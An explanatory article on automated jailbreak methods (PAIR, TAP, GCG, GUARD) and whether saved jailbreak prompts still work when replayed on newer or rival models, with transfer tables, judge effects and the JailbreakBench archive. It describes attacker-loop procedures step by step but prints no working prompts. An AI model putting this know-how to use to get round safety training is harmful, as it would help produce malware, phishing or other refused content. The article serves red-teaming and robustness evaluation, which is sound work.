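# Do jailbreak prompts refined by an attacker model still work on newer and different models?

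## How attacker loops work, and two ways to test a newer model

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing malware or a phishing email. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, but researchers have since automated the search. In one family of methods, a second language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request until the target model complies. These searches produce a collection of prompts that worked, but developers replace their models every few months. Do the old prompts still work on the replacements, or on models from other companies? If they stop working, has the newer model become harder to attack?

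An attacker loop is an attack in which one model rewrites prompts to jailbreak another, called the target model. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) describes the task as a search, for a given harmful objective, for a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is the target's response to P. The judge is a program or another language model that reads the exchange and returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that misses the point. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) gives the example of a request for a way to cut down a stop sign, for which a reply about how to make a stop sign does not count.

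### The PAIR loop and its extension

Chao, Robey and colleagues named their method Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). It requires only sending messages to the target model and reading its replies, which any paying customer can do. Each run has four steps.

1. Propose: the attacker model receives the harmful objective and writes a candidate prompt.
2. Query: the candidate goes to the target, which returns a response.
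3. Judge: the judge reads the prompt and the response and gives a score of 0 or 1.
4. Refine: after a 0, the prompt, response and score go back to the attacker, which writes a new candidate. After a 1, the loop stops and returns the prompt that worked.

The attacker's context includes every earlier candidate prompt and reply, but the target receives each candidate with no history. A successful prompt is therefore a single self-contained message that anyone can save and send to another model later.

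PAIR runs many of these conversations, called streams, side by side. The published setting is 30 streams of up to 3 rounds each, so the target receives at most 90 queries. Chao and colleagues chose many short streams because, in their trials on Vicuna (an open model with 13 billion parameters), the first or second query in a stream was the most likely to succeed. Streams longer than 50 rounds did worse because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Successful runs took an average of 10 queries against Vicuna and about 24 against GPT-4.

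The success rate also depends on the attacker model. Against Vicuna, the open model Mixtral found jailbreaks for 88% of requests, Vicuna itself for 78%, and GPT-3.5 for 69%. GPT-3.5 did worst despite being the largest of the three, and Chao and colleagues suspect this was due to its safety training and its trouble keeping to the required output format. So changing the attacker between two runs also changes the strength of the attack.

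Mehrotra and colleagues built Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, on the same loop. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of every surviving prompt (four in the published runs). An evaluator model discards variations that don't match the original request before they reach the target. After the target replies, only the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. With a single variation per round and no pruning, TAP is the same as PAIR. Against GPT-4 Turbo, removing the branching cut TAP's success rate from 84% to 48%, and removing the off-topic filter raised the average number of queries from 22.5 to 55.4.

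### Readable prompts and token strings

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which produces text close to gibberish rather than the ordinary prose of PAIR and TAP. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a short string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. The string is arbitrary at first. At each step, GCG uses the model's gradients to find single-token swaps that look likely to make the model begin its answer by agreeing, then tries a batch of those swaps and keeps the best one. A standard run takes 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or about 256,000 queries for one request.

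GCG uses gradients, which require the model's weights to compute. It can therefore attack Vicuna or Llama 2 directly, but it can attack a closed model such as GPT-4 only with strings it found on another model.

The two kinds of prompt also fail in different ways. A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds very improbable. When Chao and colleagues put such a filter in front of Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 56% to 3%, while PAIR's fell only from 88% to 81%. They also found that PAIR's Vicuna prompts transferred better than GCG's to every other model except GPT-3.5. They attribute this to readable prompts exploiting weaknesses that models share because developers train them on similar data. Mehrotra and colleagues also saw GCG strings transfer poorly, and suggest that developers may have updated their models specifically against GCG. Counting failed strings can't distinguish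 between these two explanations, and the same problem arises whenever someone tries old prompts on a new model.

### What a success rate depends on

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the judge records a success. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standard set of harmful requests with a fixed scoring procedure, write it for a given behaviour y as

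ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

where x_1 to x_N are the prompts under test, f_T(x_i) is the target's response cut off at T tokens, and c is the judge, which returns 1 or 0. The small T is easy to overlook. Mazeika and colleagues found that with the simple word-matching judges of earlier papers, changing the length of the response could move the success rate by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens. The PAIR and TAP experiments used 150.

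The formula also leaves out how many attempts the attacker gets per request. An attacker loop counts as successful on a request if any attempt works, so a larger query limit gives a higher success rate against the same model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) runs PAIR with 5 streams of 5 rounds and labels the result ASR@25, for 25 attempts, while the original PAIR setup allowed 90. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, 25 attempts would succeed on about 40% of requests and 90 attempts on about 84%. Real attempts inside a loop are not independent, but a PAIR success rate is still hard to interpret without its query limit.

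The direct-request baseline is the success rate when the tester sends the harmful request with no jailbreak. Zou and colleagues measured it on 388 requests. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8%, GPT-4 with 8.0%, and Claude 2 with none. Without this baseline, a tester may credit a jailbreak with answers the model would have given without it.

### Replay and fresh attack

A saved prompt, or artifact, is a jailbreak prompt that someone stored after it worked, with a record of the model and settings. The best-known archive is part of the benchmark introduced in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). Each entry contains the prompt, the target's response, the judge's verdict and the number of queries the attack took.

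A tester with saved prompts can examine a newer model in two ways. A replay sends the saved prompts unchanged. A fresh attack runs the attacker loop again from the start, so the attacker can react to the new model's replies. Transfer means that a prompt succeeds on a model other than the one it was found against, whether a successor or a competitor's product. Transfer decay is the drop in replay success from the original target to its successors.

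In an invented example, a loop attacks an old model with 100 harmful requests and succeeds on 60, and the tester saves the 60 prompts that worked. The tester replays them on the model's successor, and 6 work. The tester then runs a fresh attack on the successor with the same 100 requests, attacker, judge and query limit. This fresh attack could turn out in two ways.

| Invented results | Successor A | Successor B |
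|---|---|---|
| Fresh attack on the old model | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Replay of the saved prompts | 6 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Fresh attack on the successor | 55 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

Successor A has had a patch, meaning a change that stops known prompts, or one style of prompt, but leaves fresh attacks about as successful as before. The developer may have trained the model on published jailbreaks or put a filter in front of it. The old prompts may also have stopped working without a deliberate fix, since wording that happened to work on the old model need not work on a different one. The drop from 60 to 55 in successful fresh attacks could easily be chance, because the difference between two samples of 100 at those rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

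Successor B shows a deeper robustness gain, meaning that fresh attacks as well as replays succeed less often. The fall from 60 to 8 is far larger than chance would explain.

The replay row is the same in both columns, so a tester who only replayed the saved prompts would report a 90% fall for either successor and could not tell the two apart. A saved prompt that still works proves that the weakness remains, but a failure shows only that this particular wording fails, not whether the wordings the attacker would have tried next would fail too. Chao and colleagues make both points in *JailbreakBench* about defences that wrap around a model. They call the re-use of old strings "possibly the simplest type of evaluation" and treat the result as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. A high replay score is therefore more conclusive than a low one. If 50 of the 60 prompts had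 worked on the successor, that would have been enough to show it was still weak, without a fresh attack.

The direct-request baseline can reduce the replay figure further. If the successor complies with 4 of the 60 requests when asked plainly, the saved wording may account for as few as 2 of the 6 replay successes.

Results like those for successor A do occur, at least with defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model processes. Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two of the prompt-injection defences, a fixed set of old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and an adapted search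 more than 95%. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports a similar failure in newer systems, where two adaptive jailbreak attacks got through both Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules in a stored memory of risks. These experiments tested defences added to a model, not successive versions of one model, so they show that the gap between the two tests can be very large but not how often a new release produces such a gap.

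A fresh attack can also miss weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues object equally to using fixed prompt sets and to running a generic method such as TAP on a small budget, then declaring the model safe when it fails. Successor B's score of 8 applies only to one loop, one attacker model and one query limit. When Mehrotra and colleagues attacked GPT-4 Turbo using the same 50 requests, attacker model and judge for both methods, PAIR succeeded on 22 requests and TAP on 42, so a tester who ran only PAIR would have missed nearly half of what TAP found.

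### Sixty prompts or a hundred requests

The invented replay has six successes. If the tester divides by the 60 saved prompts, the success rate falls from 100% on the old model to 10% on the newer one. The old model's rate is 100% by definition, because the archive contains only prompts that worked on it. If the tester divides by all 100 requests, the rate falls from 60% to 6%. Both are tenfold falls, but the drop is 90 percentage points in the first case and 54 in the second.

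If 6 of the 60 saved prompts still work, dividing by 60 gives the survival rate of a working prompt, which is 10%. Dividing by 100 gives 6%, the share of the original requests that a person with the archive could still get answered, counting the 40 requests with no saved prompt as failures. Only the second rate is comparable to a fresh attack on all 100 requests, so "10% on replay" should not be compared with "55% on fresh attack". Scoring the fresh attack on the same 60 requests also gives a fair comparison, but it ignores the requests on which the loop failed the first time. The sample of 60 is also small, so a 95% confidence interval around 6 out of 60 runs from roughly 5% to 20%.

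The ranking of two attacks can reverse depending on whether we compare the number of prompts that transfer or the share that do. Mehrotra and colleagues took the prompts that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo and sent them to GPT-4. TAP had more prompts that worked, 24 of 42 (57%), but PAIR had a higher success rate, with 18 of 22 (82%).

| Transfer from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4 | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Share of saved prompts | 24 of 42 (57%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |
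| Share of all 50 requests | 24 of 50 (48%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

PAIR's prompts look more likely to keep working in the first row, but TAP's archive succeeds on more requests in the second. A likely reason for PAIR's result is that, as the weaker attack, it succeeded mainly on easier requests, whose prompts would work on almost any model. That is a guess, since the published counts do not break the results down by request.

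Papers use different denominators for transfer rates. The PAIR paper counts only prompts that had already succeeded on the source model. Zou and colleagues divide by all 388 test requests, which suits their method because they attach the same suffix to every request. The rate also depends on how many prompts are tried per request. Their best single suffix succeeded on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, while at least one of their suffixes succeeded on 46.9%. For the same reason, an archive with five saved prompts per request will seem to decay more slowly than an archive with one.

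### Knowing which model answered

A replay compares two models, so the tester has to know exactly which models they are. A pinned version stays the same model for as long as the provider offers it. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a new version. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page lists the alias gpt-3.5-turbo beside the pinned version gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. The model behind an alias can change often. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to the model behind the name chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Someone who replayed prompts under that name in early October and again at the end of November would have tested at least two models but recorded only one name.

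A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is pinned to one version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for a dated version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a pinned version. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a pinned name fixed, but it may change the surrounding systems, including the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and it warns that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. A new classifier could therefore block saved prompts even though the model itself hasn't changed.

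Replaying the saved prompts on the old model too, on the same day and with the same judge, provides a control that catches such effects. Every saved prompt worked at least once, but when a model's output varies from one try to the next, some of them worked by luck. If only 54 of the 60 invented prompts succeed a second time on the old model, the decay should be measured from 54. The PAIR and TAP experiments reduced the role of luck by setting the target's temperature, the parameter that controls randomness, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Some current models do not allow this. OpenAI accepts no custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, so a careful replay on that model needs several tries per prompt and a rule, fixed in advance, for how many must succeed.

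Testers often can no longer run this control on closed models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, gpt-4-0125-preview, the version of GPT-4 that PAIR attacked, shut down on 26 March 2026, and PAIR's GPT-3.5 target, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, was scheduled to shut down on 28 September 2026. Anyone who replays PAIR's GPT-4 prompts today has to rely on the success rates that Chao and colleagues recorded at the time. But anyone who has kept the weights for Vicuna or Llama 2 can still run the old model.

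## The first transfer tables for PAIR and TAP

The PAIR and TAP papers also tested their prompts on other models. In the July 2024 revision of the PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues ran PAIR against seven models with the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, using Mixtral as the attacker and Llama Guard as the judge. They then sent each prompt that had worked on GPT-4 or Vicuna, unchanged, to the other six models. They did the same with GCG strings found on Vicuna.

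Two of the targets were open models, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. The closed ones were gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, gpt-4-0125-preview, Google's Gemini, and Anthropic's Claude Instant (Claude-1 in the table) and Claude 2. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are little evidence of how saved prompts work on current models.

| Target | Fresh PAIR attack | PAIR prompts from GPT-4 | PAIR prompts from Vicuna | GCG strings from Vicuna |
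|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 71% | – | – |
| Gemini | 73% | 44% | 25% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | – | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fresh-attack column gives percentages of all 100 requests. The other columns give percentages of the saved prompts, and these are consistent with totals of 48 prompts from GPT-4, 88 PAIR prompts from Vicuna and 56 GCG strings.

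### Why old prompts seemed to beat a fresh attack on GPT-3.5

Prompts that PAIR wrote for GPT-4 worked 65% of the time on GPT-3.5, while running PAIR directly against GPT-3.5 succeeded on only 51% of requests. The transferred prompts seem to have done better than those written for GPT-3.5 itself.

The 65% rate for the saved prompts and the 51% rate for the fresh attack cover different requests. The saved prompts cover only the 48 requests on which PAIR had already jailbroken GPT-4, which are probably easier than average for any model. The fresh attack also covered the 52 requests on which PAIR had failed. Out of all 100 requests, the saved prompts succeeded on about 31 and the fresh attack on 51. A fair test of the saved prompts' wording would compare them with a fresh attack on the same 48 requests, but the table doesn't include that figure. Chance may also account for some of the gap between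 the two rates, which is only about 1.6 standard errors.

However, the replay took only 48 messages in total to get those 31 successes, while the fresh attack could send up to 90 for a single request.

Counting requests also changes the comparison between archives. On GPT-3.5, the GPT-4 prompts had a higher success rate than the Vicuna prompts (65% against 52%), but the larger Vicuna archive succeeded on more requests (about 46 against 31). On Gemini, the GPT-4 prompts again had the higher rate (44% against 25%), but the counts were nearly equal, at 21 requests for GPT-4 and 22 for Vicuna. GCG's strings had a higher transfer rate on GPT-3.5 than PAIR's Vicuna prompts but succeeded on fewer requests (32 against about 46).

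The judge, Llama Guard, may have lowered the success rates for replayed prompts more than those for fresh runs. When Chao and colleagues compared judges with human labels, Llama Guard missed 47% of the real jailbreaks and GPT-4 missed 7%. If Llama Guard misses a success in the middle of a PAIR run, the attacker writes another prompt and may succeed again. A replayed prompt gets one try, so a miss counts as a failure. However, the saved prompts had already produced answers from the first model that Llama Guard recognised as jailbreaks, which should make misses less common on the second.

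### Zero transfer to Claude

None of the prompts PAIR had saved from attacks on GPT-4 and Vicuna worked on Claude-2, and only one from each set worked on Claude-1. PAIR also failed when it attacked the Claude models directly, on all 100 requests to Claude-2 and 97 of the 100 to Claude-1. Since new prompts almost never worked either, the transfer rates can't show whether the saved prompts failed because they were written for other models.

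Llama 2 follows the same pattern, with 4% for the fresh attack and 1% or 2% for replays, but these differences are too small to interpret. Even zero successes out of 48 on Claude-2 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

In the first version of their paper, from October 2023, Chao and colleagues had drawn a stronger conclusion, that Claude might be more robust to transferred prompts in particular. Their evidence was that fresh attacks succeeded on 6% of requests to each Claude model, while no saved prompt transferred. The samples were too small to support this. If each prompt had a 6% chance of working, 30 prompts from GPT-4 would all fail about 16% of the time, and 50 from Vicuna about 5%. The real chance per prompt was probably lower, because the fresh attack had needed up to 60 queries per request to reach 6%.

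### TAP's prompts on eight other models

Mehrotra and colleagues tested a wider range of models. Several were easy to jailbreak with prompts refined against them but hard to jailbreak with prompts saved from attacks on other models. The tests used 50 requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues assembled for GCG, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. They saved the prompts that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 and Vicuna and tried them on the other models. The first table shows TAP's results, with the number of saved prompts at the head of each column.

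| Target | Fresh TAP attack | From GPT-4 Turbo (42) | From GPT-4 (45) | From Vicuna (49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B v1.5 | 98% | 33 (79%) | 29 (64%) | – |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 10 (24%) | 12 (27%) | 12 (24%) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 96% | 31 (74%) | 28 (62%) | 27 (55%) |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 94% | 34 (81%) | 31 (69%) | 20 (41%) |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 90% | 24 (57%) | – | 7 (14%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106-preview) | 84% | – | 29 (64%) | 16 (33%) |
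| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 76% | 20 (48%) | 25 (56%) | 11 (22%) |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 60% | 6 (14%) | 5 (11%) | 4 (8%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mehrotra and colleagues ran PAIR on the same models.

| Target | Fresh PAIR attack | From GPT-4 Turbo (22) | From GPT-4 (30) | From Vicuna (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B v1.5 | 94% | 15 (68%) | 23 (77%) | – |
| PaLM 2 | 86% | 3 (14%) | 9 (30%) | 7 (15%) |
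| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 81% | 12 (55%) | 15 (50%) | 16 (34%) |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78% | 18 (82%) | 19 (63%) | 10 (21%) |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 60% | 18 (82%) | – | 8 (17%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 56% | 12 (55%) | 19 (63%) | 8 (17%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106-preview) | 44% | – | 19 (63%) | 11 (23%) |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 24% | 7 (32%) | 7 (23%) | 2 (4%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama 2 again resisted both replayed saved prompts and fresh attacks. Only about a quarter of TAP's saved prompts worked on PaLM 2, an older Google model, but a fresh TAP attack succeeded on 98% of requests. PaLM 2 looks safer than GPT-3.5 when tested with replays, but less safe when tested with fresh attacks.

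TAP's saved prompts worked on Claude 3 Opus between 8% and 14% of the time. A fresh attack succeeded on 60% of requests, although it needed an average of 116 queries. The low transfer rate to Opus should therefore be read differently from the zero on Claude-2, because TAP could find weaknesses in Opus that the saved prompts mostly missed.

The tables also include three successive OpenAI models: GPT-4 from June 2023, GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 and GPT-4o from May 2024. About a third of TAP's GPT-4 prompts failed on each of the two later models. But fresh TAP attacks succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4, 84% to GPT-4 Turbo and 94% to GPT-4o, which shows no lasting gain in robustness. The success rates of fresh PAIR attacks varied more, at 60%, 44% and 78%, but also show no steady gain.

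PAIR's results on GPT-4 Turbo repeat the effect seen with GPT-3.5. When replayed, 63% of its GPT-4 prompts worked, while a fresh attack succeeded on 44% of requests. Out of all 50 requests, replaying one old prompt per request succeeded on 19, nearly as many as the 22 for a fresh attack that used up to 60 queries per request.

TAP's archives succeeded on more requests than PAIR's on most targets because they held more prompts. Claude 3 Opus was an exception, where seven of PAIR's 22 GPT-4 Turbo prompts worked but only six of TAP's 42 did. PAIR's archive was probably biased towards easier requests, as Mehrotra and colleagues also suspect. That can't fully explain the exception, because TAP succeeded on far more requests on GPT-4 Turbo and its archive probably included most of the easy ones too. The difference of one success could easily be due to chance.

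GPT-4's judgments varied from one call to the next, so Mehrotra and colleagues had it judge each replay ten times and counted a transfer if any judgment was positive. They also found that GPT-4 wrongly marked 13% of failed attempts as successes. This lenient rule and GPT-4's errors may both have inflated the transfer rates, though plain refusals seem not to have been miscounted, since none of the saved prompts sent to Llama 2 counted as a success.

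### Why 60% and 48% do not show a decline

PAIR succeeded on 60% of requests to GPT-4 in Mehrotra and colleagues' experiment and on 48% in Chao and colleagues' 2024 revision. Almost everything about the two tests was different, so these figures don't show that PAIR became less effective over time.

| | Mehrotra and colleagues | Chao and colleagues, 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 | 60% | 48% |
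| Requests | 50 from AdvBench | 100 from JailbreakBench |
| GPT-4 version | 0613 | 0125-preview |
| Attacker | Vicuna | Mixtral |
| Judge | GPT-4 | Llama Guard |
| Query limit per request | 60 | 90 |

OpenAI released gpt-4-0125-preview as a version of GPT-4 Turbo, so a closer comparison for the 48% is Mehrotra and colleagues' PAIR result on the previous Turbo version, which was 44%. The newer figure is slightly higher, but the other differences remain, so it is not good evidence of a rise either.

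PAIR's results can change even when the requests, attacker and judge stay the same. Mehrotra and colleagues ran PAIR with the setup from the 2023 version of Chao and colleagues' PAIR paper. Their success rate was 60% on GPT-4, compared with 62% in the original, and 86% on PaLM 2, compared with 72%. They attribute such differences to randomness in the attacker and to changes in the target or judge models over time. With only 50 requests, a gap of 14 points is less than two standard errors.

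The choice of judge can change the measured gap between TAP and PAIR. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP led PAIR by 40 percentage points when GPT-4 was the judge, but by 18 points when Mehrotra and colleagues judged the replies themselves without knowing which method had produced them.

Query counts have a similar problem. Mehrotra and colleagues report an average of 39.6 PAIR queries on GPT-4, which includes failed runs that use up the whole query limit. Chao and colleagues reported 16.6 in 2023, counting only successful runs. The average could therefore more than double even if GPT-4 had not become harder to attack.

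The two versions of the PAIR paper also report very different transfer rates from Vicuna to GPT-3.5, 12% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. The 2024 version changed the requests, attacker, judge and query limit, so the increase doesn't show that GPT-3.5 became more vulnerable to old prompts.

An appendix to the 2024 revision repeats PAIR's 2023 results on AdvBench, including the 62% on GPT-4, but changes the heading of the PaLM 2 column to Gemini. The column's success rate (72%) and query count (14.6) are unchanged, so the new heading is probably a mistake. The 72% and the 73% reported for Gemini in the main results may therefore be for different models.

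### A later comparison with PAIR

In *GUARD*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how well prompts from PAIR and from their own attacker loop transferred to other models. Unlike PAIR, GUARD leaves the harmful request unchanged and has language models write and revise a scenario to precede it. For each of 500 harmful questions based on government guidelines for AI, Jin and colleagues saved the prompts that each method produced against each target, then replayed them on other models.

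The prompts PAIR developed against Vicuna succeeded 17.4% of the time on Llama 2 and 27.8% on GPT-3.5. GUARD's scenarios succeeded more than 60% of the time for every pair of models. The highest rate was 81.8%, from Vicuna to LongChat, another small open model. That was almost as high as the 82.6% GUARD reached when it attacked LongChat directly.

These rates seem to cover all 500 questions, including those where the original attack failed, since 17.4% and 27.8% of 500 are exactly 87 and 139. If so, the 27.8% on GPT-3.5 is comparable to the 46 out of 100 requests in Chao and colleagues' 2024 results, not to their 52%.

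The 17.4% on Llama 2 is surprising, because in the earlier experiments PAIR's Vicuna prompts worked on Llama 2 once in 88 tries and never in 47. The scoring is a likely reason. Jin and colleagues classify replies by looking for stock refusal phrases, and GUARD's own loop stops when a reply is sufficiently unlike a refusal. Either rule can count a vague or irrelevant reply as a success, which the earlier judges were meant to reject. Jin and colleagues found that phrase matching agreed well with human ratings, but they checked this on plainly asked questions, where refusals usually follow standard wording. Replies to jailbreaks are often harder to classify. The questions were also different, so the result doesn't show that Llama 2 had become easier to attack.

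GUARD's lead over PAIR is more informative than either method's success rate, because both were tested on the same questions. But the scoring may favour GUARD, because its loop optimised directly for replies that don't resemble refusals, while PAIR's optimised for a high score from GPT-3.5. The paper also lists one target as gpt-3.5-turbo-0603, which is probably a misprint for gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, the version in Mehrotra and colleagues' tables.

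### Do readable prompts exploit shared weaknesses?

Chao and colleagues argue that readable prompts exploit weaknesses common to models with similar training data. If so, these prompts should transfer better than token strings found on the same model, and they usually did. PAIR's Vicuna prompts worked 27% of the time on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini, while GCG's strings worked 4% of the time on each. In Mehrotra and colleagues' test, GCG strings never worked on five of the eight other models.

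However, 57% of GCG's strings worked on GPT-3.5 in the 2024 results. Zou and colleagues had already noticed that GCG strings from Vicuna transferred well to OpenAI's models, and suggested that this was because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. That fits the idea that similar training data creates shared weaknesses, but it also means that unreadable prompts can exploit them.

The rival explanation is that developers had specifically blocked GCG strings. This would account for the 4% on GPT-4, but OpenAI released the tested version of GPT-3.5 several months after Zou and colleagues published GCG. If it blocked the strings on GPT-4, it apparently didn't block them effectively on GPT-3.5.

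Similar training data is not enough for prompts to transfer. Vicuna 13B v1.5 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so the two models share most of their early training. Yet none of TAP's 49 Vicuna prompts worked on Llama 2, while 27 worked on Google's Gemini Pro. Chao and colleagues attribute Llama 2's resistance to Meta's extensive safety training, which may have removed weaknesses that the two models would otherwise have shared. New attacks run directly on Llama 2 failed almost as often as replayed prompts, so it had few weaknesses for any saved prompt to exploit.

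Shared weaknesses also don't explain why transfer works much better in one direction than the other. If Vicuna and GPT-4 share a weakness, a prompt that exploits it should work on both models, whichever one it came from. Yet 29 of the 45 TAP prompts that jailbroke GPT-4 also worked on Vicuna, but only 7 of the 49 that jailbroke Vicuna worked on GPT-4. The simplest explanation is that Vicuna was easier to jailbreak, so a prompt could succeed on it and still be too weak for GPT-4, while a prompt that got past GPT-4 was usually strong enough for Vicuna.

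How hard each target is to jailbreak explains much of the rest of TAP's table. Among the targets other than PaLM 2, the prompts that jailbroke GPT-4 Turbo transferred least to Llama 2, then to Claude 3 Opus, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These four models ranked in the same order when TAP attacked them directly. Vicuna, Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were the easiest of these targets on both measures.

PaLM 2 does not fit, because it was as easy as Vicuna to attack afresh but only 24% of the same saved prompts worked on it. Its weaknesses must have differed at least partly from those of the models on which TAP found the prompts. This is the best evidence in these tables that transfer depends on how similar the two models are as well as on how hard the target is to jailbreak, but it comes from only one model. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing targets that are equally hard to attack afresh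 but differ in how closely they resemble the source model.

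## The JailbreakBench archive and later re-tests of its prompts

The transfer tables for PAIR and TAP give success rates, but repeating those tests on a newer model requires the prompts themselves. When Chao and colleagues introduced JailbreakBench in 2024, they complained that much of the earlier work was impossible to reproduce because researchers withheld their prompts or code, or relied on commercial models that kept changing. Public collections were also disappearing. Jailbreak Chat, a website where users voted on handwritten jailbreaks, went offline and, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), survives in web-archive snapshots from 2023.

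JailbreakBench therefore makes its saved prompts free to download, along with its 100 harmful requests and a standard scoring procedure.

### What the archive contains

Each entry covers one request, one attack and one target model. It records the prompt, its result, the type of harm, and the number of queries and tokens used. The archive also stores the attack's settings. In one published example, PAIR queried Vicuna 30 times for a phishing email, and the fifth query succeeded.

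The 2024 paper describes entries for four attacks: PAIR, GCG, the most popular template from Jailbreak Chat, and a handwritten template combined with a random search for a suffix. The targets were Vicuna 13B v1.5, Llama 2 7B, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-4-0125-preview, all at temperature zero with replies limited to 150 tokens.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
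| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Jailbreak Chat template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Template with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

These are percentages of all 100 requests, so PAIR produced 174 working prompts in total. GCG's figures for the two GPT models come from strings found on Vicuna.

Chao and colleagues used Llama 3 70B as the judge. It agreed with human labels on 90.7% of 300 test cases, about the same as GPT-4. They preferred it partly because its weights are public, while OpenAI could change GPT-4. Later testers can therefore score replayed prompts with the same judge. Using the same judge matters because *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that a different evaluation procedure could move one attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

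Llama 2 resisted nearly everything in the earlier transfer tables. In these results, PAIR failed on all 100 requests, but the random-search attack succeeded on 90. Llama 2 therefore had plenty of weaknesses that PAIR missed with its default settings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that PAIR struggles against heavily safety-trained models and may need different prompt templates or settings for them.

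The 34% on GPT-4 may also understate what PAIR could do. PAIR averaged 51 queries per request on that model, but the average would have been at least 59 if all 66 failed requests had used the full limit of 90. Some of the failed runs probably stopped early because the judge inside the loop accepted a reply that Llama 3 later rejected.

The starting point for measuring decay is uncertain. The archive records PAIR success rates of 71% on GPT-3.5 and 34% on GPT-4. The 2024 revision of the PAIR paper reports 51% and 48%, using the same requests, attacker model, query limit and OpenAI model versions but a different final judge. If a fresh PAIR attack on a newer GPT model succeeded on 40% of requests, that would be a rise from the archive's GPT-4 figure but a fall from the paper's.

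JailbreakBench's requests are harder than AdvBench's, which also makes results on the two benchmarks difficult to compare. On GPT-3.5, PAIR succeeded on 89% of the 18 JailbreakBench requests taken from AdvBench and 65% of the 55 that Chao and colleagues wrote.

### Missing replays on newer models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have reported how many of the archive's PAIR prompts still work on a successor of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, or on another company's later model, though several studies have run similar tests.

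For *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), researchers showed DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, four randomly chosen jailbreaks from JailbreakBench and had it write new ones. Compared with requests sent without a jailbreak, the new prompts raised the success rate by 42.5 percentage points on DeepSeek-R1 itself, 62.5 on Llama 3.1 8B and 72.5 on Gemma 2 9B. Later models were therefore still vulnerable to prompts modelled on old ones, but the study did not test the four originals, which might have failed on all three models.

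*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) tried prompts made for one model on others, with Llama Guard as the judge. The researchers wanted to train and test a jailbreak detector, so they kept only the prompts that succeeded on each model, 404 in all. A transfer rate can't be calculated from these prompts alone, because it also requires the number that failed. The study also used the familiar models Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

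Someone could therefore use the archive's prompts to measure transfer decay, but the archive itself doesn't show how quickly PAIR prompts stop working or whether they last longer within one company's models than across companies. Replaying only the GPT-4 prompts would also give an imprecise estimate. If 17 of the 34 working prompts succeeded on a successor, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 34% to 66%.

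Publication also complicates later re-tests. Chao and colleagues shared the prompts with leading AI companies before releasing them, and hoped that developers would train models on them. A developer who did so would have patched the same prompts that a later tester would replay.

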